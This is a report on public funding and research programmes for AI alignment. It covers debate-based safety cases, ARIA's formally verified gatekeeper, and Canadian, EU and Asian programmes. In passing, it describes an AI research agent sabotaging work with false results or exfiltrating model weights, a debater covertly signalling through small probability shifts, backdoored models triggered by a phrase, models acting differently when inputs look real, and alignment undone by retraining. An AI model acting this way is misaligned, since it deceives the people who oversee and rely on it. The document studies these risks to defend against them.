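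But an honest prover could lose in the same way. If all 100 steps are true and the estimator is only 99% sure of each, the result is still 0.37. The protocol's guarantee therefore requires the honest argument to be "stable", meaning that small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion. An argument that holds if any 90 of its 100 steps are true would be stable, since 99% confidence in each would be more than enough. Historians often argue like this, from many separate pieces of evidence. A mathematical proof usually needs every step, although a computer can check a proof if someone writes it in a suitable language.

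### A safety case built on debate

In *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (2025), Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving asked what else a developer would need to show. They imagined an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that work, for example by reporting false results. The company uses debate to train the agent to be honest. The argument that the agent is safe rests on four claims.

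| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The agent has become good at debate | It tried enough strategies in training and did not hold back on purpose |
| An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest | Honest arguments win despite hidden flaws and the judges' mistakes |
| The agent stays honest in use | The company keeps training it on the work it actually does |
| The setting can tolerate some dishonesty | A few false answers cannot cause a disaster |

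The last claim is necessary because training through debate would make the agent honest only most of the time. An agent that lies in 0.1% of 10,000 tasks tells ten lies. Ten false results across a large research programme might do little harm, especially if other researchers repeat the experiments. But if the agent could copy the company's newest model to an outside computer, even one dishonest act could do serious harm. Buhl and colleagues called their work a sketch because nobody yet knows how to establish all four claims for a real system.

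Holland and colleagues at Australia's national science agency found a problem that remains even when the right side wins. The prover has to state its probabilities accurately, but small errors don't change the outcome. It can therefore shift its figures slightly up or down and use the pattern to tell the judge something unrelated to the question. Each shift conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The researchers propose checking several rounds together for persistent small errors, which makes more work for the judge.

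Training may also fail to produce the debaters that the theory describes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should start from what systems can learn. This seems right, since the PSPACE result shows what perfect debaters could prove but gives no method for training them. The same worry motivates the safety case's claim about exploration, because a model that never tries an honest argument in training cannot discover that honest arguments win.

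### Checking the work of a single AI

Chen, Kalai and Xi, whose work the Alignment Project supported, tried to adapt debate to use only one AI. Debate requires two AI systems of equal ability, one of them truthful, and a developer may not have such a pair. But earlier researchers had proved that no efficient method with a single AI works for every task that relies on a black box. For instance, if the result depends on every one of a million human judgements, the judge has to check them all.

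Chen and colleagues therefore considered tasks whose result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the human judgements are wrong. In one of their protocols, the AI carries out the task and lists each question it would ask a person and the answer it expects. It then sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so it cannot later change the list undetected. It also uses a standard cryptographic method to prove that the listed answers lead to the claimed result.

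The judge picks 2/ε questions at random and asks a person to answer them. If more than a fraction ε of the AI's answers are wrong, the chance that she misses all the wrong ones is at most

(1 − ε)^(2/ε) ≤ e⁻² ≈ 0.14.

For ε = 1%, she needs to check 200 answers, whether the task involved ten thousand judgements or ten million. Checking 600 reduces the chance of missing every error to about 0.25%. Both numbers are far below 20 million, partly because the protocol assumes that each question has one fixed answer, whereas the 2024 debate protocol allows people to answer the same question differently.

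This method and prover-estimator debate both need tasks that can tolerate a few errors. Chen and colleagues suggest creating that tolerance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This would correct occasional mistakes but not a bias they all share. The method also requires a description of how to do the task, even if the judge has no time to do it herself. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem how to handle tasks that nobody knows how to do, and they have not yet tested their protocols in practice.

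Other researchers are already extending this work. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) relies on a judge's ability to return a computer program to an earlier state and ask it a different question. Unlike a human witness, the program does not remember the first question, so it cannot adjust its second answer to match its first.

### The move to Resolution

When UK AISI announced the first grants in February 2026, it expected to open a second round that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Members of the team that ran the fund were leaving, which may partly explain the change.

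Irving and two colleagues from the alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, helped found Resolution, a Berkeley nonprofit first called Sequent. Their partners came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. More researchers from the alignment team were to follow. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to work on several theoretical approaches at once, because none is very likely to succeed alone.

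Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave Resolution $160m, made up of a $108m base grant and $52m that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The base grant alone is about three times the size of the Alignment Project's fund. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, whereas the Alignment Project took almost seven months from its launch to its first awards. A private foundation choosing one group it trusts can move faster than a public body choosing among 800 applicants.

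In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving says he left to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He calls the institute his favourite job to date and writes that friction with the rest of government had in many ways fallen because good results had earned staff more freedom. He planned to remain an adviser and invited experienced research directors to apply for his position. His departure is therefore weak evidence that a ministry is a bad place for alignment research.

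The founders argue for independence mostly by explaining why they did not join an AI company. They want to be free to raise the alarm if they find alignment is too hard, and to avoid the narrowness that Irving sees in company research. A government institute could offer much of that independence, though ministers may not want their own staff to raise the alarm in public.

Their argument for scale is harder for a ministry to answer. They want AI systems to do much of the research, which requires expensive computing, and they expect companies to share their newest models only with organisations that have strong security. One large organisation can spread those costs over many projects. Resolution also promises salaries well above those at universities and most nonprofits. UK AISI already has priority access to models and substantial computing, but a ministry would struggle to spend more than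 $100m on a single team of theorists.

Resolution will not replace everything the Alignment Project did. It has a small budget for grants to others, but it is mainly looking for experienced researchers who need little supervision. Its founders admit that this may worsen the shortage of senior people and reduce opportunities for younger ones. The Alignment Project brought in people from other disciplines and gave them expert help, which the field will need if it is to grow.

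In October 2026 UK AISI still listed alignment among its research subjects, alongside safeguards and control. That month Järviniemi and colleagues published their inquiry into Mythos 5, so the institute is still testing models for misalignment even though several of its theorists have left. The 60 funded teams are also still working, but most of their grants will have ended by early 2028 if they follow the recommended 24-month limit. The institute has not announced a date or budget for the academic grants that may follow.

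## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) helped fund the Alignment Project, which invited researchers from many disciplines to choose their own questions. For its own work on AI safety, ARIA instead put £59m behind one man's idea. He proposed that people could safely use a powerful AI system without knowing what goals it had learned, if a simple program first checked a mathematical proof that the system's output would do no serious harm.

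### An agency with permission to fail

Parliament created ARIA in 2022 for research that other public funders find too risky. The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* allows the agency to favour research with large potential benefits that "carries a high risk of failure". The government planned to invest £800m, according to the official notes on the act.

Ministers fund ARIA, appoint its chair and can give it orders on national security grounds. They cannot dissolve it before February 2032, and after that they need the approval of both Houses of Parliament. UK AISI has no such protection. However, ARIA's founding act allows ministers to fund it but does not require them to, so a hostile government could leave the agency open with very little money.

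ARIA's programme directors have wide freedom over what to fund, and serve three-year terms that can be extended by two years. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) argues that the time limit makes directors drop weak projects sooner. ARIA took this model from DARPA, where ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, used to run a programme.

The first director of Safeguarded AI was David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, who had helped invent the cryptocurrency Filecoin. He published his plan in February 2024, and the programme started in the middle of that year.

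### A model, a specification and a proof

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) begins with the limits of testing. Testing can show that a system behaves dangerously, but a tester who finds no dangerous behaviour has learned little about the prompts and situations she did not try, and users will try many more. Dalrymple wanted a numerical limit on the chance of harm that covered every situation in an infinite range.

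*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods that each combine a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a formal statement of what must not happen there, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system satisfies that statement.

One application Dalrymple had in mind was balancing an electricity grid. An AI system might decide, minute by minute, how much power batteries and gas plants should supply. In Britain the current alternates about 50 times a second (50 hertz). This frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, and if it falls too far, automatic equipment cuts off some customers to protect the rest of the grid.

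The world model describes what the grid might do next. It contains equations for how the frequency responds when supply and demand differ, how quickly each plant can change its output, and how often plants fail. Where good records exist, as for errors in the wind forecast, the model gives probabilities. For other unknowns, such as the number of new solar panels in a district, it may give only a range, and the guarantee then has to hold for the worst value in that range. Engineers must be able to read and correct the model, because the guarantee depends on it.

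The specification might allow at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that the frequency leaves the range from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz during the next day. Dalrymple's own example counts only harm that would not have happened if the AI system had done nothing.

One kind of proof uses a danger score, B, which the AI system assigns to every possible state of the grid at every minute of the day. The verifier checks two conditions:

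1. B is never below 0, and it is at least 1 whenever the frequency is outside the limits.
2. From any state within the limits, the average score a minute later is no higher than the score now.

If both conditions hold, then

chance of leaving the limits that day ≤ B at the start of the day.

Gambling works the same way. If a gambler starts with £1, never borrows and plays only games that are fair or worse, her chance of ever reaching £10,000 is at most 1 in 10,000. If her chance were higher, she could stop when she reached £10,000 and leave with more than £1 on average, which is impossible in such games. A grid that starts the day with a score of 0.0001 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching 1.

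Finding a suitable score for a real grid is very hard, and the AI system may search for one by any method, including training another neural network. Checking a score is much easier, so the verifier can be a short program that people understand completely, and nobody has to trust the system that produced the proof. If the check fails, a backup controller with stronger guarantees takes over, though it runs the grid less efficiently. Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper.

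This safety-by-design approach avoids some of the hardest problems in alignment. A system gains nothing by recognising a test, because the proof covers every situation in the world model. A hidden goal also can't lead the system to break the specification, as long as the world model is right.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, in which case the proof says nothing about what will happen. The overall limit is then

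P(breach) ≤ 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101,

or about 1%. A proof 100 times stronger, with a bound of one in a million, would reduce this only from 1.01% to 1.00%. Halving the chance of an omission would reduce it to 0.51%. The 1% is also somebody's estimate, because no proof covers it.

On 9 August 2019 lightning struck a power line north of London. A gas plant and an offshore wind farm lost output almost at once, and many small generators switched themselves off. The grid operator had enough reserve power to cover the loss of any one large source, but not all of these losses together. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz and about a million customers lost power. The software on some trains responded to the low frequency by shutting them down, and they could not move until a technician arrived. A model built the day before might well have omitted the wind farm's reaction to lightning, and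 would almost certainly have omitted the trains' response to low frequency.

Critics think such omissions will be normal. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay on LessWrong, answers several of them, including Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had given a talk called "Formal Verification is Overrated". One commenter on the essay called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind were feasible. Another asked how anyone would specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology, since this would require a reliable model of human psychology.

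Some critics say the approach promises too much. Andrew Dickson, another critic, wrote that its supporters expected failure rates of 0%. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that a specification can limit the probability of harm without ruling harm out, as the grid specification does. This is correct, but it does not address omissions.

Engineers can account for gaps in their knowledge by making the model allow a wider range of behaviour. If they don't know how a wind farm will react to lightning, the model can allow any reaction, including the loss of all its power, and the guarantee will hold whatever the wind farm does. But each such allowance makes the proof harder to find. If the model allows every plant to fail at once, no controller can meet the specification.

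Dalrymple's plan also includes a monitor that compares readings from the grid with what the model allows. If the monitor caught 90% of important omissions in time for the backup controller to prevent a breach, the limit in the example would fall from about 1% to 0.11%. The commenter who found the models risible liked this idea, but thought monitoring would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That seems wrong, because the guarantee depends on a condition that the monitor checks. A fairer worry is that a backup controller would have had little time to act in 2019, when the trouble spread within seconds.

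Dalrymple chose applications that scientists already understand in principle and that are difficult mainly because they have many interacting parts, such as electricity grids, rather than subjects like human psychology. This choice answers much of the criticism of the programme, but it also limits what the programme can do for alignment. A gatekeeper could make an AI system safe enough to run a grid without helping anyone show that a general-purpose assistant gives honest advice.

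### The money, the teams and their results

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's total funding at £59m. The original plan divided the work into several parts and reserved the largest single award for machine learning. Innovate UK Business Connect gives the budget for software and interfaces in *ARIA* and the budget for the first applications in a second notice.

| Part | Purpose | Original plan | Position in 2026 |
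|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Mathematical languages for models, specifications and proofs | Many small research projects | 15 of 22 projects active in August, 7 closed |
| Software and interfaces | Store models, check proofs and help people to review them | £14.2m for three to six teams | Continuing, with a wider purpose |
| Social science | Decide who sets acceptable risks, and how | Two to four teams | Continuing |
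| Machine learning | Adapt frontier models to build world models, find proofs and train controllers | £18m for one organisation | Cancelled before the award |
| Applications | Use the method in real industries | £5.4m for about ten teams, then larger projects | £20m call for cybersecurity in place of the larger projects |

Many of the theory teams use category theory, the mathematics of how structures fit together. They want engineers to be able to connect models from different fields, so that, for example, a lockdown in an epidemic model changes electricity demand in a grid model. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the teams intend to jointly produce a "dissertation-length definition" of the languages. Mirco Giacobbe's project at the University of Birmingham is about proofs that work like the danger score.

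One of the 22 projects that ARIA lists was close to agent theory. In that project, which has now closed, Vanessa Kosoy of the research organisation ALTER worked on a mathematical theory of learning agents and their safety.

In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced nine applications teams, two of them led from Oxford. The start-up HASH led a team working on medicine supply chains. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models and identified where the method would be most useful. Longterm Wiki also lists a project at the University of Exeter on AI decision support for energy systems. This was useful preparation, but not yet the working demonstration Dalrymple had planned.

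### Why the plan changed

Dalrymple hoped that a demonstration would change how countries and companies compete over AI. In a simple game-theory model, he supposed that people expected safe methods to take 30 years and to earn, in the meantime, 3% of what unrestricted AI could earn. Nobody would then want to wait. If a successful programme changed these expectations to 13 years and 6%, each player would be willing to wait provided the others did too. These numbers were assumptions, but they explain why he cared so much about economic value, since a safe but unprofitable gatekeeper would not have persuaded anyone to hold back.

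The plan began to change in autumn 2025. ARIA (2025) had invited organisations to apply for the £18m machine-learning award by 1 October. But every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and he now thought ordinary models would soon do much of what the award was for. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalls telling two colleagues that he would probably reject every application. The agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately. Ilan Gur, then chief executive, agreed, and the £18m went to the programme's software tools instead.

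ARIA then cancelled the second stage of applications in industries such as energy and medicine, and moved that part of the programme to cybersecurity. The gatekeeper was meant as a safer alternative to giving everyone direct access to powerful models. That made sense only if developers might keep their most dangerous models from open release, because a gatekeeper around one model does little to protect people from someone who can use another without one. ARIA concluded that rapid AI progress had proved the assumption about open release wrong.

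In spring 2026 Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser after almost three years in charge. His successor, Nora Ammann, had helped run it from the start. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wrote that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to advanced AI and will finish at the end of 2027.

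ARIA's £20m cybersecurity call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers three to six teams about £3m each to build software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. A team might secure the network connections of power stations, for example. In each eight-week cycle, the builders spend six weeks creating and verifying a component, an independent team attacks it for a week, and the builders spend the last week studying the results and choosing a harder target. In November 2026, ARIA had not yet announced the first-round winners and was accepting further applications.

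### Cheap proofs and difficult specifications

Formal verification worked before AI could help with it, but it was very labour-intensive. A DARPA programme that ended in 2017 produced verified flight-control software for a helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

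AI has greatly reduced the effort needed to prove that software is correct. In a 2025 test with 12,504 formal specifications, general-purpose models wrote programs and proved them correct for 82% of tasks in one verification language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. Models have improved considerably since then. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes how developers of the proof language Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression program. They proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

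A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, so proving it doesn't show that a program compresses anything. Dalrymple argues that AI systems find it much harder to cheat a proof checker than an ordinary test, because a proof has to cover every case. But a system can still exploit a gap in the specification, just as other systems exploit gaps in scoring rules. As proofs become easier to produce, people will need to spend more of their time checking that the specification matches what they intended.

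AI's new skill at finding proofs therefore supports the original plan's central idea that an untrusted system can search for proofs while a small, trusted program checks them. It also made part of the £18m award unnecessary. It is less clear that the rest was unnecessary, because the winner would also have trained controllers in a way that made them easy to verify. A better general-purpose model can help engineers do this, but it does not by itself give them a verified controller for a power grid.

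The move to cybersecurity makes the modelling problem much easier, since engineers can describe a program far more completely than a power grid. ARIA's call covers only attacks that arrive as data over a network or other connection. It excludes attacks that rely on deceiving staff, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers or physical leaks of information from hardware. ARIA estimates that the attacks it does cover account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would leave most of that cost. The programme's method suits cybersecurity better, but the move doesn't show that the critics were wrong about the physical world. One commenter called the original claims risible, and another who broadly agreed still thought the plan could help with software security.

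Verified software could still help control a misaligned AI system. ARIA's suggested targets include the software that runs AI models, and proven barriers between computer systems could limit the damage if a model tried to break out. But Ammann writes that how much AI can help with verification depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is, and lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

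### One director instead of a panel

Dalrymple wrote in 2024 that most people considered guarantees of this kind either impossible or impracticable. ARIA could back an unpopular idea because it needed to convince only a few people. A panel of reviewers would probably have been reluctant to spend £59m on it. The NSF's reviewers, choosing among safety proposals at about the same time, mostly funded researchers with established methods.

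His freedom was just as useful for dropping work he no longer thought worthwhile. A few conversations were enough to redirect £18m that would otherwise have funded it. By contrast, some of the NSF's safety grants could run until 2028 largely following plans written before 2024.

ARIA had paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for the machine-learning award, but it stopped the competition close to the deadline. The applications teams could finish their current projects, and a few may receive extensions, but the larger projects they had been preparing for will not happen. These cancellations may make good researchers hesitate to rearrange their careers around another director's plan.

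The decision also had little outside scrutiny. According to Dalrymple, all four people who took part in it worked for ARIA. A review panel would have been slower, but it might have asked which of the award's tasks frontier models were really about to take over, and kept some of the money for the remaining tasks.

Outside interests matter more when so few people make the decisions. In September 2026 ARIA's founding chair, Matt Clifford, resigned after an MP raised concerns about his new job at Anthropic, as Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported. AI companies could benefit from Safeguarded AI, since Dalrymple expects them to use its open-source tools to train their next models, but nothing suggests Clifford influenced the programme on Anthropic's behalf.

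Those tools will need maintenance after 2027, and Ammann has not yet settled who will provide it. Some related research will continue in Scaling Trust, a nearly £50m ARIA programme on secure cooperation between AI agents. ARIA's *Funded projects* for that programme lists research on "self-proving" models, which learn to give a checkable proof with each answer.

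## Programmes in other countries

In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised up to C$300m to LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build AI systems without goals of their own. That is nearly three times the budget of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which is also based on one researcher's idea. Most other public programmes outside the United States and Britain give much smaller grants, often for research on privacy, fairness or misinformation.

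### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

Canada launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with an initial budget of C$50m over five years, according to Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. CIFAR, a research charity that also runs much of Canada's national AI strategy, received C$27m of that to fund independent researchers, as Davidson reports in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (2026).

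The National Research Council, the Canadian government's research organisation, handles projects that the government chooses. In CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024), the council promised to "lead research projects to mitigate risks". Its share of the institute's original 2024 budget is not public, but the council and the institute's own staff together had at most C$23m. A new national strategy pledged C$50m to the institute in June 2026, according to McLauchlan's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (2026). It is unclear whether this adds to the 2024 budget.

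CIFAR's programme began with current and emerging risks and left aside the possibility that far more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival, as Lowey explains in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (2025). The programme's definition of AI safety covers discrimination, deepfakes and cyberattacks as well as loss of human control. The table counts a project as alignment research if its published description is mainly about making AI systems behave as people intend, or about the theory behind that.

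| Awards | Projects | Funding | Projects on alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Catalyst grants, June 2025 | 10 | C$1m | 3 |
| Solution Networks, November 2025 | 2 | About C$1.4m | 0 |
| Alignment Project grants, February 2026 | 4 | C$660,000 for the first year | 4 |
| Second Catalyst grants, March 2026 | 8 | Just over C$1m | 1 |

By this count, alignment received about C$1.1m of C$4.1m. The two networks deal with fabricated evidence in court and with languages that AI serves badly. Their figure is CIFAR's 2025 spending minus the Catalyst grants.

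*CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes the first ten projects. Gillian Hadfield is using debate to improve how AI agents reason about social norms, and Sheila McIlraith is turning documents such as training manuals into formal rules for agents. Other researchers are building a flight recorder for automated chemistry laboratories and a tool for detecting foreign propaganda.

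Research outside alignment can still cover topics that companies neglect. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, is using CIFAR funding to study the risks of companion chatbots. Strauss and colleagues had found no company papers on emotional attachment to chatbots.

First-round Catalyst grants lasted one year and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers. CIFAR spent C$2.4m in 2025, and at that rate its C$27m would last more than 11 years. It seems able to afford longer grants, although new programmes often spend slowly at first.

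### Measuring failures that ordinary tests never show

The four Canadian projects in the Alignment Project each receive C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Zhijing Jin is looking for mathematical guarantees about groups of AI agents, an area that companies have neglected. Yonatan Kahn is generating training data from simulated particle physics. Because he knows the structure behind the data, he can check whether a model has learned it, which is rarely possible with ordinary text.

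Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta wants to measure AI failures that are too rare for ordinary tests to detect. Without these measurements, a developer cannot tell whether an update has made the failures more common. Statisticians have tools for rare events, but AI evaluators seldom use them.

One standard tool is multilevel splitting, which researchers have used to estimate the risk of collisions between aircraft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI agent steals data in one run in a million. Estimating that rate with a standard error of 10% would take about 100 million ordinary runs. But the theft has three steps. The agent has to find a password, log in with it and copy the data. If it takes each step in 1% of the cases where it has got that far, then

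P(theft) = 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one in a million.

The evaluator can estimate each factor separately. She runs the agent 30,000 times, and in about 300 runs it finds a password. She saves those 300 situations and continues each one 100 times with fresh random choices, to see how often the agent logs in. She then does the same for the last step. If the runs are independent, the relative standard error of the final estimate is about

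√(3 × 0.99 / (0.01 × 30,000)) ≈ 0.1,

or 10%, after 90,000 runs instead of 100 million.

In practice she would need more, because runs that continue from the same situation resemble each other. The method also depends on recognising the early steps. A model with a planted backdoor may switch from normal to dangerous behaviour in response to a single phrase, with no intermediate steps to measure. If a model takes the first step only when its inputs appear to come from real users, the estimate will be far too low, however many runs she adds.

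### Public money for LawZero

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025. It reportedly raised US$30m from donors at the start and later won a major grant from the Gates Foundation (The Logic, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). Its public funding consists of C$150m from Canada and €100m from Germany (Yoon, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*, 2026). LawZero (2026) describes the public total as "up to" C$300m, so the lab may receive less.

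Canada and Germany are backing Yoshua Bengio's LawZero with $300 million, which will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and a dedicated computing system in Canada (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). Canada's share is three times the original five-year budget of its AI Safety Institute.

LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system intended to analyse information and give answers based on evidence without pursuing goals (Fortin, *Canada et Allemagne misent jusqu’à 300 M$ sur l’IA de Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). It could be used as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's planned action would cause harm.

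Bengio's C$100,000 Catalyst grant from CIFAR supports related work on generative flow networks, neural networks that learn to produce possible explanations in proportion to their probability. If three explanations have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the network should produce each about that often. A system that always gave its best guess would produce only the first, but a guardrail must also account for the others.

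Suppose an AI agent wants to delete some old files. The guardrail considers it 95% likely that the files are spare copies, in which case deleting them has a 0.1% chance of causing harm. It gives a 5% chance to the theory that they are the only copies, in which case the chance of harm is 40%. The overall risk is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4 ≈ 0.021,

or about 2%. If the developer allows no more than 1%, the guardrail blocks the deletion, even though the most likely theory says that it is almost certainly harmless.

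As with ARIA's gatekeeper, the answer is unreliable if no human or machine has thought of the true theory. Training could also go wrong in a common way, since a system that predicts well on its training data may have learned something other than honest prediction. And people could turn even a perfect predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which of a thousand actions was most likely to achieve some goal and carrying out that action. A system without goals would therefore still need rules about who may use it and for what.

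LawZero chose to be a nonprofit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures". Large grants from two governments make it harder to stay insulated from government pressure. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, praised Scientist AI for strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity", which is a different aim from finding out whether the approach works. If the approach fails, LawZero will have to report this to two governments that have spent heavily on offices and computers.

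### The European Union

Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, has a budget of more than €90bn. It has no separate budget for alignment, and no total for its alignment research is public. The project with the name closest to alignment is ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, which began in September 2022 with about €7.5m for three years. CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre, led 26 universities, institutes and companies. They worked on robustness guarantees, on training models without sharing private data, and on keeping people in control of decisions, which is the only one of the three areas close to alignment.

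The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, buys research more directly. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth €9.08m in total to help it assess the risks of these models. One of the six lots was on loss of control over AI systems. The contractors have to supply risk models and tests that a regulator can use, so they have little opportunity to study what it means for a model to have a goal. But the AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it, whereas UK AISI and US CAISI have relied on the companies' agreement.

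### Japan, Singapore and Australia

The Japan Science and Technology Agency, a grant agency, began funding teams in 2020 through a programme on trustworthy AI. Teams in its CREST scheme usually receive between ¥150m and ¥500m (roughly US$1m to US$3m) over about five and a half years, a much longer period than CIFAR or the Alignment Project offers. One team, led by Isao Echizen at the National Institute of Informatics, works on detecting and countering fake videos and other false information.

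The same institute opened a centre for research on large language models in April 2024, with government funding to make such models more transparent and reliable. It has released a model with 172 billion parameters, along with the training data. Alignment researchers can use it for the same kinds of experiment as Ai2's open models, which are much smaller. Japan publishes no figure for spending on alignment specifically.

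Singapore put S$50m into a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022. In 2024 the government made the centre the national AI safety institute and announced another S$50m for research on online safety, including tools that detect deepfakes. It does not publish how much of either sum goes to alignment.

In Australia, the national science agency CSIRO, the state of South Australia and the University of Adelaide announced an A$20m Responsible AI Research Centre in late 2024. Its research topics include misinformation and AI that can explain its actions. A year later the federal government promised A$29.9m for an AI safety institute, which has since joined the Alignment Project's funders. The Australian work closest to alignment may be research on debate by Holland and colleagues at CSIRO.

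### China

The National Natural Science Foundation of China runs a long-term programme on "explainable and generalisable" AI methods. Its calls have offered smaller projects up to about 800,000 yuan (US$110,000) over three years and larger ones about 3m yuan over four. Many of these projects concern the mathematics of neural networks or their use in science. In late 2023 the foundation also invited proposals on generative AI, offering about 500,000 yuan per project. One of the six topics was how to align large models with human values and safety requirements.

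The foundation has supported some work that is clearly about alignment. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025), Ji, Wang and colleagues at Peking University asked why a little further training can undo a model's good behaviour. They trained models first on examples of desirable answers, then on small numbers of undesirable ones. The models that had seen more desirable examples lost their good behaviour faster at first, apparently reverting to what they had learned in pretraining. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

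Ji and colleagues attribute this to pretraining using vastly more text than alignment training, so that a small amount of further training changes what the model learned in alignment much more than what it learned in pretraining. If this holds for frontier models, a company that releases a well-behaved open-weight model cannot expect it to stay that way once others retrain it. The study used small models, but a company selling access to a closed model has less reason to investigate the question.

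The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institution, has proposed an "AI-45° Law", under which safety should improve as fast as capability. On a graph of safety against capability, progress would follow a line at 45 degrees. But the angle depends on the units, and nobody has a scale for equating a gain in honesty with a gain in programming skill. The laboratory has had more success with particular models, such as SafeWork-R1, released in 2025, which it trained with reinforcement learning to reason about safety as well as to solve problems.

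The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the national and city governments helped set up, has worked with Peking University researchers on alignment. Neither the academy nor the Shanghai laboratory publishes a budget for safety research.

### Why national totals mislead

The phrase "trustworthy AI" causes much of the confusion. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission set out seven requirements for it, including human oversight, technical safety, privacy, fairness, transparency and environmental well-being. A project on any of these can count as trustworthy AI, so a country could spend heavily under that heading without funding any alignment research.

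Translation can also make spending on alignment research look larger than it is. The German word *Sicherheit* and the Chinese word *anquan* can each mean either safety or security. In October 2026 a German technology site ran a headline about €250m for "sichere KI", which an English reader might translate as "safe AI". As Hesse explains in *Bundesregierung* (2026), the figure is the upper limit of a contract for secure AI platform services. Adding it to Germany's €100m for LawZero would more than triple the country's apparent spending on alignment research, although the contract funds none.

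The term "alignment" has several meanings. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) lists CIFAR's second group of Catalyst projects, including "Performative empathy and deceptive alignment", which studies whether a chatbot's show of sympathy leads patients and doctors to trust it too much. Alignment researchers normally use "deceptive alignment" for a model that behaves well in training to pursue a different goal later. In China, rules on generative AI require its output to uphold "core socialist values", so research on aligning a model with values may include research on political censorship.

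Grants also pay for different things. The Chinese foundation's figures generally cover direct costs but not the salaries of permanent staff, whereas AI Forge's limit of $1.5m includes salaries and overheads. A Chinese professor with 3m yuan (about US$420,000) may therefore do more research than an AI Forge grant of the same dollar value would fund. Comparing grant sizes is less informative than comparing what the projects study, how many people work on them and for how long.

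### What small funders can do

A small budget goes further on theoretical work than on experiments with frontier models. C$165,000 would pay for very little of the computing needed to train a large model, but it can support a statistician and a postdoctoral researcher for a year. One of CIFAR's second-round Catalyst projects uses economic theory to study how a model should balance the wishes of people who disagree. One of its techniques is quadratic voting, in which casting n votes on an issue uses n² credits, so a person with 100 credits can cast ten votes on one issue or five on each of four. This lets people show how strongly they care, which a simple majority vote does not. The researchers also have to consider people who misstate their preferences to gain influence over the model.

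Small funders can also share the cost of running a programme. Canada promised C$1m to the Alignment Project through CIFAR, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. This was about 2% of the fund's eventual size. In return, four Canadian teams got computing and expert support that CIFAR did not have to organise alone, and Canadian researchers can use the results of all 60 projects.

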